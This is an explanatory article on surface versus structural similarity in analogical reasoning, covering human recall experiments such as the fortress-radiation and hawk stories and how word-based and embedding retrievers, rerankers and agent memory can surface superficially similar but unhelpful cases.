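# Surface similarity in retrieval: how examples that only look relevant mislead people and AI systems

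## What is the difference between surface and structural similarity?

Two situations have surface similarity when they are alike in wording, objects, characters, setting or topic, and structural similarity when they are alike in the relations that matter for a solution, such as causal order, constraints or method. Psychologists who study analogy drew the distinction to describe how people reason from past experience. It now matters in computing too, because many AI systems handle a new question or task by first looking up old texts that resemble it.

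The target is the new problem, and the source, which psychologists also call the base, is the remembered or stored case that someone applies to it. A driver whose car will not start on a cold morning (the target) may remember a morning last winter when the battery had died (the source) and fetch the jump leads. They will help if the battery has died again, but not if the tank is empty, because then the two mornings share a car, a driveway and the cold but not the cause of the failure.

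### Three comparisons with water

Gentner (1983) distinguished analogy from literal similarity in *Structure-Mapping*, a founding paper in the psychology of analogy. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) illustrated the kinds of similarity with three short comparisons in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*.

"Milk is like water" is a literal similarity. Both are liquids that look and feel wet, and they behave alike when poured or spilled. "Heat is like water" is an analogy. Heat has no colour and wets nothing, but it flows from hot to cold much as water flows from high to low, and a bigger difference in temperature or height drives a faster flow. "The glass tabletop gleamed like water" is a surface match. The tabletop shines like water, but nothing else about water helps us understand the table.

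More precisely, two descriptions can match at three levels. Their objects can share attributes, such as being countries or being shiny. Their events can share first-order relations, which are relations between objects, as when X shoots at Y in one story and P fires at Q in another. Whole stories can share higher-order relations, which connect events, mainly by cause. An analogy shares both kinds of relations but need not share attributes, while a literal similarity shares all three. A surface match shares only attributes and first-order relations. For example, two stories that each contain a country and a shooting are a surface match when the shootings happen for different reasons.

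Structural similarity also depends on how the relations connect. "A causes B, and B causes C" has the same structure as "x causes y, and y causes z", but not the same structure as "x causes y, and z causes y", where two causes share one effect, even though all three contain two causal claims. Gentner and Markman (1997) use the analogy "1 is to 3 as 3 is to 9" to show how surface similarity can suggest the wrong match. The two 3s are identical, but matching them would break the analogy, because one is the larger number in its pair and the other is the smaller. The correct match is 1 with 3 and 3 with 9.

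Both kinds of similarity come in degrees. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that a planet and an electron may both be round but otherwise look little alike, while each orbits something in its own system. The comparison counts as an analogy because the similarity lies almost entirely in the relations. A stored case that shares the target's structure but not its surface is called a distant analogue.

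### Four stored cases and one problem

Six households arrive at a food pantry within a few minutes, and the queue becomes unmanageable for the one volunteer at the counter. Wang (2026), in *Context-Triggered Associative Retrieval through Lexical Conditioning*, uses this situation to contrast two memories, one of a theatre that staggered coat collection and one of a problem with donation paperwork. The table adds two invented cases to cover the remaining combinations of surface and structural similarity, and gives each case a one-line record. The record for the target, the food pantry case, is "Families arrive at the food pantry together at noon and overwhelm the volunteer."

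| Stored record | Similar surface? | Similar structure? | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food pantry gave families separate times, and the volunteer coped. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At noon the food pantry volunteer refiled the families' misplaced paperwork. | Yes | No | No |
| The theatre released audience rows in turn, so the cloakroom attendant coped. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The gardener moved tomato seedlings indoors before the first hard frost. | No | No | No |

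The structure here is many people arriving at once at a service that cannot add capacity, and the remedy is to spread out the arrivals. The fixed capacity is part of the structure. Wang treats adding capacity as a different intervention from staggering arrivals, so a bakery that hired a second cashier for the morning rush would be a poor source for a pantry that has only one volunteer.

### From recalling a case to using it

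Gentner and colleagues list six steps in reasoning from a past case. Two of them, adapting and abstracting, are optional. The steps are as follows, with the theatre as the source and the pantry as the target.

1. Access: the pantry organiser thinks of the theatre.
2. Matching: theatregoers correspond to households, the cloakroom attendant to the volunteer, coats to food parcels, and the final curtain to noon.
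3. Drawing inferences: the theatre let people out in turn, so perhaps households could come in turn.
4. Adapting: a pantry has no rows of seats, so the organiser hands out time slots instead.
5. Judging soundness: the organiser asks whether the idea really holds for the pantry.
6. Abstracting: the organiser may keep the general lesson, "spread the arrivals when you cannot add staff", for another day.

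An inference from an analogy is a guess, so its soundness must be checked separately. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, requires that the correspondences be consistent and that the inference not contradict known facts about the target. When there is a goal, the inference should also bear on it. The pantry plan could fail the second test. A theatre controls when each row leaves, but time slots will not separate the six households if they all depend on the same noon bus.

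Access has to find a useful case among everything stored, whereas matching, adapting and judging work on a case already in view. Petersen and colleagues note that the useful case may have little or no surface likeness to the target, so access can fail even when the later steps work well. An organiser who never thinks of the theatre gets nothing from it, even if they would quickly see the point once a friend mentioned the cloakroom. Access can also retrieve the wrong case. An organiser who thinks of the paperwork instead can reject it after careful judgement but may still not think of the theatre.

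Gentner and colleagues proposed that people retrieve examples from memory mainly by surface similarity but judge whether an analogy is sound mainly by shared relations. Psychologists have since tested and disputed this proposal.

### How software searches a store of texts

A computer needs a way to turn "resembles" into arithmetic. The classic method, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe in a textbook chapter, treats a text as a bag of words. It ignores word order and records only how often each word occurs. Every text becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The program then compares the query's vector q with a stored text's vector d by cosine similarity:

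cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Dividing by it keeps a long text from scoring higher just because it contains more words. For word counts, the result ranges from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

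Without small words such as "the" and "at", the target and all four stored records have eight words each, and no word repeats within a record. The dot product is therefore the number of shared words, and the denominator is √8 × √8 = 8. The paperwork record shares five words with the target (noon, food, pantry, volunteer, families) and scores 5/8, or 0.625. The earlier pantry case shares four and scores 0.5. The theatre and tomato seedling records both score 0.

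So a word-based search that returns one result returns the paperwork, the only useless pantry record. It ranks the theatre, the distant analogue, level with the seedlings. Practical systems refine the counts by giving more weight to rare words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo", which occurs in one play, gets a weight of 1.57, and "good", which occurs in all of them, gets 0. Weighting changes many rankings, but it cannot raise the theatre's score, because the dot product is zero when no words are shared, whatever the weights.

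Modern retrievers address this dependence on exact words with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. The list typically has a few hundred to a few thousand entries, according to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), and no entry stands for a particular word. Training arranges the numbers so that texts with related meanings tend to lie close together, so "attendant" can be close to "volunteer". An embedding retriever computes the embeddings of all stored texts in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's embedding, compares it with the stored ones, usually by the same cosine formula, and returns the k texts with the highest scores, called the "top k".

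With embeddings, the theatre would probably score higher than the seedlings, but that may not be enough for it to be retrieved. Wang explains that a useful case can score above unrelated ones and still be left out, because many pantry records with similar wording fill all k places. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) reports that embedding search follows literal surface content when surface and structural similarity favour different examples.

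Word counts and embeddings are both used on the assumption, stated explicitly by Jurafsky and Martin, that a text's similarity to the query is an estimate of its relevance. This works well for a question about the premiere of *The Magic Flute*, because a passage with the answer will very likely mention the opera. It works much less well for a problem whose best precedent comes from a different setting, such as a cloakroom, because the description of that precedent may not resemble the query.

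Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the top results from the first search. It processes the query and a candidate together, so it can take account of how the details of the two texts relate, whereas the retriever computes each vector separately. Doing this for every stored text would take far too much computation. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, suggest reranking the top hundred hits and passing on six to twelve passages. With that cutoff, a distant analogue that the first search ranks 101st is not reranked.

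### What happens to the retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches the top k passages for a question and puts them into a language model's input along with the question, and the model then generates an answer. Developers use RAG to supply facts that were not in the model's training data, such as recent events or a company's internal documents. Any poorly chosen passages also become part of the material the model uses to answer.

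The inserted text can also be a demonstration, a solved example for the model to follow. In a simple case from van Duijn and colleagues, the input pairs English words with their French translations and ends on "cheese", in the hope that the model will continue with "fromage". The system's builder can choose the demonstrations by hand or let a retriever pick solved problems that resemble the new one. Because a demonstration shows the model how to proceed, one with the wrong method can do harm even if every statement in it is true.

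Agents are language models that act over many steps, for instance by browsing websites or running code. In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) define an agent's trajectory as the sequence of its observations and actions on one task, (o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T). Agent memory is a store that persists beyond a single task. At step t, the agent uses its current observation o_t to search the store M for related material, m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t), then chooses its next action based on its instructions, o_t and m_t. Some stores hold facts, such as a user's preferences. Others hold experience, which *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes as trajectories, successes and failures, skills and strategies. *LifeMem* (2026) notes that a common design keeps trajectories in a database of embeddings and retrieves them by similarity of meaning to use as examples.

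The query in such a system is often just a description of the present situation, full of names, objects and places. It may not include the relation that would make an old case useful. Staggering doesn't appear in the pantry's record because the organiser hasn't thought of it yet.

### Why the error is hard to notice

Searching by surface similarity usually works because, as Gentner observes, surface and relational similarity often occur together in ordinary life. A person or developer who relies on surface similarity will therefore often succeed, but cannot tell from those successes when a case will have one kind of similarity without the other.

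On those occasions the retrieved case still looks relevant. The paperwork record mentions the pantry, the families, the volunteer and even the hour, so a quick reader would call it a good match. Its score doesn't reveal the problem either, because at 0.625 it is higher than the score of the pantry record that contains the remedy. The better source is missing from the results, and an organiser who has never seen the theatre record has nothing to compare the paperwork record with. Luo and colleagues describe a related problem in agent memory, where outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign because it remains close in meaning to the query after it has stopped being true. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) argues more broadly that retrieved experience often fits the surface too closely and can mislead an agent when the task or environment changes.

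Wang's remedy, in principle, is to treat a retrieved case as a candidate and adopt its solution only after a person or a later process has checked that its premises hold in the new situation. That check is easy in the pantry example, because misplaced forms clearly do not cause queues. It is harder when the retrieved case is a long record of a software repair for a fault that had the same error message as the new one but a different cause.

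## What do people recall when they meet a new problem?

Psychologists tested whether people think of a useful source on their own by giving them one and then setting a problem it would help to solve. They often used the radiation problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker described in 1945. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. One good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up to a destructive dose only where they meet, at the tumour.

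### The general and the doctor

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, put the same solution into a war story. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads that lead to it from every direction hold mines that a large force would set off. The general therefore splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time. The story has no patient and no rays, so it is a distant analogue of the radiation problem.

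Students could use the story once they knew it might help. In an experiment with 143 undergraduates, those who read a story were told that it might contain hints. Of the students who read about the fortress, 76% proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of those who read no story. Another group read about a general who splits the army in the same way, but to stage a parade that will impress a dictator. This story described the manoeuvre in almost the same words, yet only 49% of the group found the solution. The story helped more when both the general's problem and remedy resembled the doctor's.

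In another experiment, 27 students memorised three stories for what looked like a test of recall, with the fortress story in the middle, and then tried the radiation problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 (20%) found it, and two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories.

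The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 small statements. Students with the hint recalled 32 of them on average, and students without it recalled 34. The students who failed to use the story therefore had it in memory, but the problem did not bring it to mind. They may also have thought of the general and dismissed the idea. Perfetto, Bransford and Franks (1983) examined that possibility in *Constraints on access in a problem solving context*, for information that people had learned before a problem-solving task. They concluded that people's failure to use the information was not a result of retrieving it and then rejecting it.

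Removing the two other stories may have helped a little. Of 37 students who learned only the fortress story, 43% found the solution before the hint, compared with 20% of those who learned all three stories, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end, 76% of the 37 had found it. Some of them had worked on the radiation problem for ten minutes before reading the story, and they were no more likely to see the connection than the others.

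Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, followed this work with another series of experiments, which also tested whether comparing two stories helps. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, summarized the whole line of research. About 10% of students solve the radiation problem unaided, about 30% after reading the fortress story, and about 75% when also told that the story may help. Since 10% would have solved it anyway, perhaps only 20% thought of the story and used it without prompting.

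Even 20% may be too high, because the students met the story and the problem in a single session and some could have guessed that the experimenters had paired them for a reason. Holyoak and Koh cite work by Spencer and Weisberg (1986), who put a delay or a change of setting between the two and found no transfer. A flaw in the analogy might have made the story harder to use, since the general wants to protect the attacking troops while the doctor wants to protect the tissue around the target. But according to Gentner and colleagues, a replication by Keane that dealt with this flaw produced much the same results.

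In a separate study, Keane gave some people an earlier story about a surgeon instead of one about a general. When they reached the radiation problem, they recalled their story much more often than people who had read about the general. Both groups used their story equally well once they had it in front of them. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe a similar contrast across several studies. Novices in statistics or programming often work from earlier examples in the same subject, but transfer a solution far less often when the problems come from different subjects and look unalike.

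### Karla the hawk

Problem-solving experiments only indirectly measure what people recall. Someone may recall a story but not mention it because they decide it is no use, or may recall it but not know how to apply it. Gentner and colleagues therefore gave people no problem to solve and asked them what a new story reminded them of.

In the first experiment, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) read 32 short stories, 14 of which were filler. About a week later, they read 18 new stories (the cues), each of which matched one of the 18 originals that were not filler. They wrote down any original that came to mind, in as much detail as they could.

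One original was about Karla, an old hawk. A hunter shoots at her and misses, because his arrows have no feathers. Karla realises that he wants hers and gives him a few, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. He goes off and shoots deer instead. Each student then read one of three cues for this story:

- **Surface match.** An eagle called Zerdia gives feathers to a sportsman in exchange for a promise not to attack eagles. He shoots her anyway, and as she falls she sees her own feathers on the bolt.
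- **Analogy.** Zerdia is a small country that makes very good computers. Its neighbour Gagrach attacks, but the missiles miss. Zerdia offers to sell Gagrach some computers, and Gagrach promises never to attack again.
- **Match in events alone.** Zerdia the country sells Gagrach a computer in exchange for a promise of peace. Gagrach attacks anyway, with missiles that Zerdian computers guide to their targets.

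Every version contains an attack, a handover and a promise. In the hawk story and the analogy, a failed attack leads to the handover, which brings peace. In the other two versions, the handover comes first and helps the attacker.

The experimenters guarded against some simpler explanations. Every student read the same original stories, and the experimenters rotated the cues so that no kind of cue was paired with more memorable stories. They replaced the original wording with synonyms in the cues, so repeated words could explain little of the recall. They also ended each original with a detail that none of its cues hinted at, such as the deer, to check whether students remembered the story or had inferred it from the cue. Two judges scored what the students wrote without knowing which kind of cue had prompted it.

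Students recalled the original story after 78% of the surface matches, 44% of the analogies and 25% of the matches in events alone. They then rated each pair of stories for soundness, meaning how well someone could draw conclusions about the second story from the first. On a five-point scale, the analogies averaged 4.40, the surface matches 2.80 and the matches in events alone 2.74. Surface matches therefore prompted the most recall, but the students judged them hardly better for inference than matches in events alone. Across the pairs, recall and soundness had no reliable correlation.

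Structure had some effect on recall. Compared with matches in events alone, adding shared causes raised recall by 19 percentage points, while adding similar characters and objects raised it by 53. The gaps were smaller for the final details. Students recalled 26% of these after surface matches, 21% after analogies and 13% after matches in events alone.

### Three other explanations

The eagle story may have been more like the hawk story overall, in which case surface similarity would have no special role. Gentner and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with students at the University of Illinois. They added literal similarity cues, such as a story about an eagle whose attacker misses, receives feathers and promises peace. They also rewrote the soundness instructions, which had warned the first group against superficial resemblances, and had separate groups of students do the ratings.

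The raters judged the analogies to be both more similar to the originals than the surface matches were (4.09 against 3.40) and more sound (4.16 against 2.70). Yet students recalled the original after only 12% of the analogies, compared with 53% of the surface matches, the opposite of what we would expect if recall depended on overall similarity. Literal similarity cues, which shared both surface features and causes with the originals, led to recall 56% of the time, so sharing the causes as well added almost nothing.

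Surface matches may also have helped recall indirectly, by leading readers to infer structure. Readers who see that one country invades another may imagine the usual causes of war, and those causes might then remind them of the original. For the third experiment, the researchers therefore wrote cues that shared only characters and objects with the originals. In one pair, the original is about two small countries beside a warlike neighbour, while the cue is about two weak nations that compete for tourists until a hurricane bankrupts them and their richer neighbour.

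Cues that shared only objects with the originals brought back 17% of them, compared with 7% for analogies, although *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* later found no such advantage for this kind of cue. Shared objects did not explain everything in the third experiment either, because surface matches, which also shared events, brought back 52% of the originals.

| What the cue shared with the original | Recall, experiment 1 | Recall, experiment 2 | Recall, experiment 3 |
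|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, events and causes (literal similarity) | not used | 56% | 62% |
| Objects and events (surface match) | 78% | 53% | 52% |
| Events and causes (analogy) | 44% | 12% | 7% |
| Events alone | 25% | 9% | not used |
| Objects alone | not used | not used | 17% |

The fourth experiment tested whether students had taken in the causes in the stories and still remembered them a week later. Students at Northwestern University read the same originals and, after a week, chose which of two new stories better matched one they had read. Choosing between a literal similarity and a surface match, they picked the literal similarity 82% of the time. Both options had characters and events similar to the original's, so these students must have remembered something about the causes. A second group chose between an analogy and a match in events alone, and picked the analogy 55% of the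 time, no better than chance. They had read the same originals and presumably remembered them just as well, but reading about warring countries did not help them recall what they knew about a hawk.

People recalled surface matches more often than analogies in all three recall experiments. The recall rate for analogies is less certain, since it was 44% among the MIT students but only 12% and 7% among the Illinois students.

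### When the familiar story has a different solution

Being reminded of the hawk by the eagle does no harm in a memory test, but what people recall matters more when it supplies a method for solving a problem. Ross (1984) studied this in beginners, and *Abstract Knowledge and Reliance on Similarity in Statistical Problem Solving* (Micco, 1993) describes the experiments in some detail.

In one study, people learned two ways to perform each operation in a word processor, one while editing a poem and the other while editing a restaurant review. Later they edited a new poem or review and thought aloud as they worked. When they remembered an earlier edit, it was usually from the same type of text, so they remembered the method they had learned with that type, although either method would have worked.

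In another experiment, Ross taught several principles of probability, each with its own story line. In one story, readers of a film magazine matched baby photographs to actresses. Some test problems had a similar story line and needed the same principle, some had a similar story line but needed a different principle, and some had a new story line. Compared with a new story line, a similar one improved performance when the problem needed the principle taught with that story and worsened it when the problem needed a different one. The second effect is negative transfer, which means doing worse with a past case than without it.

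The confusable principles included combinations and permutations, which differ in whether order counts. There are 120 ways to choose three photographs from ten if order doesn't matter, and 720 if it does. Someone who recalls the wrong photograph problem and copies its formula will be off by a factor of six, and the details about photographs won't help them notice the mistake.

Ross (1989) separated recalling an earlier problem from using it correctly. Gentner and colleagues report that a similar story line greatly affected whether people recalled the earlier problem, but had little effect on whether they applied its principle correctly. But other surface features can interfere at that later stage. Ross (1987) gave people the right formula and asked them only to fill in the numbers. If golfers had been the larger set in the practice problem, people tended to put fishermen in the same place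 in the formula for the new problem, even when the fishermen belonged elsewhere. Novices commonly work from an earlier problem, according to *Annual Technical Report* (1990), a report on learning from such remindings.

Surface details can also sway judgements that don't rely on a formula. Gilovich (1981) asked political science students how a government should respond to an invented foreign crisis. Some read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars on freight trains, meant to evoke the Second World War. Others read that they were fleeing in small boats, meant to evoke Vietnam. The means of escape had no bearing on the crisis, but in Micco's account the students who read about boxcars recommended more intervention than those who read about boats or those in a neutral group.

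A past case can also keep people from thinking of other solutions. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment with the 143 undergraduates, students who had read no story suggested an average of 2.12 solutions other than converging rays, compared with 1.17 for those who had read the fortress story. In another of their experiments, 45 students first invented their own plan for the general and could then draw on it for the radiation problem. Of the 24 whose plan sent small groups one after another down the same road, 10 suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading the rays out this way fails because the healthy tissue in their path receives the same treatment as the tumour. The instructions asked for every idea, including rejected ones, so it is unclear how many of these students thought it would work.

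### Structure also affects access

Holyoak and Koh found much more spontaneous transfer than the fortress story had produced. Their participants were 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and tried to work out how to repair an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could fuse the filament but would shatter the glass, and a weak laser would do nothing. With no hint, 81% proposed using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of a group whose textbooks left out the radiation problem. The delay and the new setting make it unlikely that the students had guessed what the experimenters wanted.

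A laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does, and glass around a filament is also structurally close to tissue around a tumour. To separate the effects of surface and structure, Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of the lightbulb story and used them as sources for the radiation problem. They changed the surface by replacing the laser with ultrasound, which jars apart a fused filament. They changed the structure by varying the reason for using several beams. In two versions, a single strong beam would break the glass, just as a strong ray would harm the tissue. In the other two, no available machine was strong enough on its own, so the surroundings did not need protection.

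| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before students got the hint, switching from laser to ultrasound lowered the success rate from 51% to 26% on average, and changing the reason lowered it by a similar amount, from 54% to 23%. After the hint, changing the instrument made little difference (68% against 64%), but changing the reason still lowered the rate from 78% to 54%. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature a stored case shares with the problem, superficial or structural, adds to the case's activation in memory, and that the case comes to mind when the total is high enough.

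This is hard to reconcile with the second hawk experiment, in which shared causes added almost nothing to recall. The results may differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Students who solve a problem have both recalled a case and judged it worth using, so the figures before the hint may partly reflect how well they judged structure as well as what they recalled. The lightbulb evidence is also narrow, as Holyoak and Koh acknowledge, because it comes from variations of one story with a single surface change.

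Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) nevertheless found that structure affected reminding itself. People were sensitive to remote analogies even after reading the material only briefly, with no instruction to learn it, and distant analogues still produced reliable remindings after up to a week. The effect held in their third experiment, which addressed the possibility that people had also thought of stories that were not analogous but had left them out.

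### What experts recall

The students who read about Karla could tell a sound match from a poor one, but judging a story about feathers and promises takes no special training. Mathematical problems are harder to judge. Reed (1987) asked people how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another, and found that they relied heavily on surface similarity. They sometimes preferred a problem that only looked similar over one that looked different but worked the same way. Gentner and colleagues suggest that these people may have lacked the knowledge to use the less obvious match.

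Expertise changes how people see a problem. When Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked people to sort physics problems, novices grouped them by objects such as pulleys and slopes, while experts grouped them by the laws of physics needed to solve them. Experts might therefore use those laws to search their memories too.

Novick (1988) tested stronger and weaker mathematics students ("experts" and "novices"). The students studied problems that included both surface matches and distant analogues of a new problem they later had to solve. In one pair of distant analogues, the first story was about vegetables in a garden and the second about members of a marching band, but both solutions began with finding a lowest common multiple. If rows of three, four and six each leave one person over, the band has one more member than some multiple of 12. Both groups often recalled a surface match first,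 but the experts rejected it sooner. In a version with a misleading earlier problem, 54% of the experts applied the correct principle, compared with 22% of the novices.

Even so, 46% of the experts used the wrong procedure. Micco points out that Novick had not checked whether they understood the right one, so some of them may not have known a better procedure. In her own experiments, Micco taught people principles of probability or rules of inference and confirmed that they had learned them. A story line that reminded them of a problem with a different solution still made them more likely to use the wrong procedure than a new story line did. Micco attributes this to people using a remembered example as a shortcut, even when they could work from the principle.

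Years of practice do not remove the influence of a similar-looking example. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) showed doctors photographs of skin disorders with their diagnoses, and two weeks later showed them new photographs of the same disorders. The doctors chose the right diagnosis more often when a new photograph looked like one they had already seen. This was true of both first-year residents and family doctors with an average of 15 years' experience.

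## Is the surface bias in human memory real or a product of the experiments?

Most of the evidence for a surface bias comes from experiments in which people read short invented stories or problems. Since about 2000, several psychologists have argued that this setup makes recall by structure look rarer than it is. A group in Geneva and Paris has run experiments in which structure influenced recall more than surface similarity did, and a group in Argentina has replied with experiments that found the opposite.

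### What the critics object to

Some critics argue that participants have little reason to think hard about the stories in these experiments, such as the one about Karla the hawk. Minervino and Trench (2022), in *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval*, reject the critics' conclusion but describe the complaint fairly. Participants read as many as 32 inconsequential stories in a row, whereas the past cases that people reason from in life are usually very familiar. Hofstadter and Sander argued in 2013 that people have given those cases their full attention and consolidated them over time. Recalling a case repeatedly may also make it more general in memory, so that it comes to mind in settings unlike the original.

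Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) therefore let people draw on their own knowledge. As Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) describe the task in *Bridging the “retrieval gap”*, participants imagined that a non-profit organisation had hired them to persuade citizens and the government that a political strategy was justified or flawed. Most of the participants' analogies came from outside politics and economics.

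That result doesn't show that structure guided their memories. Olguín and colleagues, from the Argentine group, objected that participants may have made up some analogies on the spot and may have known more distant cases than close ones. Someone who knows three relevant political episodes and three hundred from sport and family life will produce many distant analogies, even if each political episode is easier to recall.

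The other complaint is that the surface matches also share some structure. In both the hawk story and the eagle story, a bird gives a hunter feathers in return for a promise, and the main difference is whether the hunter keeps it. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020) made this argument about such pairs in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, and their participants also saw shared structure in some of them.

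Recalling a similar case with a different outcome can also be useful. In an example from Minervino and Trench, a friend arrives early for an appointment with a busy nutritionist and is seen early. You remember arriving early at a doctor's and waiting anyway. That memory gives you a reason to doubt that arriving early generally works.

The shared bargain cannot fully explain the hawk results, though. Stories that matched only in events had the same bargain and betrayal, yet they prompted far less recall than the surface matches did. At most, the bargain helped when the characters were also similar.

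### Pizza trucks and birthday cakes

Raynal and colleagues wrote new stories to remove the overlap. In each of three experiments, people read several stories and then a new one, the cue. One earlier story resembled the cue only on the surface, and another shared only its structure.

In one cue, a man sells pizza from a truck in a popular spot. When a rival parks nearby, he gives the rival generous advice about dough, and the rival moves away out of gratitude. The distant analogue is about two girls attracted to the same boy. The surface match is about two pizza makers whose customers love their traditional Italian suits, and who later put on German clothes and sell sausages.

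The researchers used soundness ratings to check that the surface matches lacked shared structure. In the later experiments, they added more surface matches, then more source stories and a filler task. According to Minervino and Trench, people in the three experiments recalled about 80% of the distant analogues, nearly four times the rate for surface matches.

Minervino and Trench suspected that the short reading list had made this possible. With only six to eight stories to remember, a participant could go through them one at a time and pick the best fit, which nobody can do with a lifetime of memories.

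Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024), in *The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events*, tested that objection with video clips of about 30 seconds. In one cue, a party guest finds a hair on her slice of cake, gives the slice to someone else and takes the last clean one. An earlier clip showed a student offering a newcomer his wobbly chair and taking the last good one. Another showed a couple blowing out candles on their anniversary cake.

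After watching six clips, 113 people reported that the cue reminded them of exactly one. Of these, 72% reported the distant analogue and 19% the surface match. The distant analogue's lead was smaller in a second version, where the shared structure was someone giving up the last item for another person. With nine clips instead of six, the figures were 82% for the distant analogue and 10% for the surface match.

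When the researchers replaced the chair clip with a clip of the same two students simply sitting down together, 88% of those who reported a single clip chose the anniversary, so the cake was not just a weak reminder.

Raynal and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that people mentally replayed all nine clips, but nine clips seen within about a quarter of an hour are a small set. The instructions also asked anyone who thought of several clips to report only the best match. Someone who thought of the anniversary first and the chair a moment later would have reported the chair, so the figures may partly reflect people's judgement of which clip matched best.

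### Objects alone, or objects and events?

The Argentine group noticed that the pizza stories lacked shared events as well as shared structure. The stories have objects in common, but the two men in Italian suits do almost nothing that the rivals do. In *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, the group tested shared objects and shared events as separate kinds of surface match.

In one cue, a tennis player keeps bragging to his friends about his beautiful girlfriend. A friend gets sick of it, invites her to a party and ends up in a relationship with her, and the player regrets his boasting. The earlier stories included these:

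- **Distant analogue.** A scientist boasts to graduate students about a new theory. One of them, tired of this, takes the scientist's notebooks and claims authorship.
- **Objects and events.** A footballer's pretty wife goes to a party with a teammate, who later becomes her husband. The footballer then starts boasting that he was once married to her.
- **Objects only.** A handsome footballer owes money to a beautiful woman. He takes his teammates to a party where she happens to be working, and she brings up the debt.

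Each of the two experiments had 60 students. All of them read the distant analogues, but half also read matches in objects and events, while the other half read matches in objects only. The second experiment used analogues that were further from the cue. In its version of the boasting story, a rich family enjoys its private playground in full view of poorer neighbours, who use it without permission when the family goes on holiday.

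| Surface match that competed with the distant analogue | Surface match recalled | Distant analogue recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and events, experiment 1 | 96% | 53% |
| Objects only, experiment 1 | 59% | 76% |
| Objects and events, experiment 2 | 97% | 28% |
| Objects only, experiment 2 | 72% | 71% |

Both times, stories that matched in objects and events were recalled far more often than stories that matched in structure. When only the objects matched, neither difference was statistically reliable, so similar characters and props alone did not reliably prompt more recall than a shared structure. Recall was high overall, perhaps because the students had to write the stories out from memory soon after reading them.

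The design favoured the matches that were retrieved most often, those in both objects and events, in one respect. If a distant analogue shared, say, five relations with the cue and an objects-only match shared five objects, a match in both objects and events shared five of each. It therefore shared about twice as many features with the cue as either of the others, not counting the causal links that only the distant analogue shared.

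Raynal and colleagues replied that the winning stories still shared some structure with the cues. In another set, the cue and the story that matches it in objects and events are both about a thrifty woman who needs a repair she can barely afford. The original paper described such matches as having no structural overlap. The journal version, *Accessing distant analogues over surface matches* (Trench, Tavernini and Minervino, 2025), describes them as having partial structural similarity, but too little to support useful inferences. Its results follow the same pattern.

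The two groups therefore disagree partly about what counts as structure. A story that repeats several events from the original will almost always share some goal or difficulty with it, and so have some structure in common.

### When stored cases compete

The results in the table also depend heavily on what else is in memory. The figure for distant analogues fell from 76% to 53% in the first experiment, and from 71% to 28% in the second, when the competing items matched in both objects and events instead of objects alone.

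Wharton and colleagues had studied a different kind of competition, between two stored stories that had equally little surface similarity to the cue. In one cue, a unicorn called Elle fails to swim across a river and decides that the land on the other side was probably worthless anyway. One stored story is about John, who gets a rejection letter from Yale and says that people at such universities are pretentious. The other is about Derrick, who fails a gymnastics tryout and blames his own lack of talent.

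People recalled stories like John's more often than stories like Derrick's, so structure can determine which story people recall when surface similarity does not. When the researchers told one group to write down the first two stories that came to mind and leave nothing out, stories like John's also tended to come first.

But similar social situations had a large effect too. In another cue, a colleague sets Lisa up on a date, much as a counsellor arranges for John to meet a recruiter. Participants recalled about twice as many stories from cues of this kind as from cues like Elle's. In one comparison, they recalled stories with a similar situation but a different moral more than twice as often as stories with the same moral but a different situation, even though other students had rated the pairs with the same moral at least as similar overall as the pairs with similar situations.

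Competition from examples with surface similarity may matter less when people are working on a problem. In *Analogical Reasoning During Hypothesis Generation*, Leon, Rivas and Trench (2024) asked students why an invented kind of rubber tree flowers only once in its life. All the students had read that female pangolins breed only once, because pregnancy releases a substance that stays in the body and blocks ovulation. Some had also read about trees that no longer renew their bark because the heavy rains they need have stopped.

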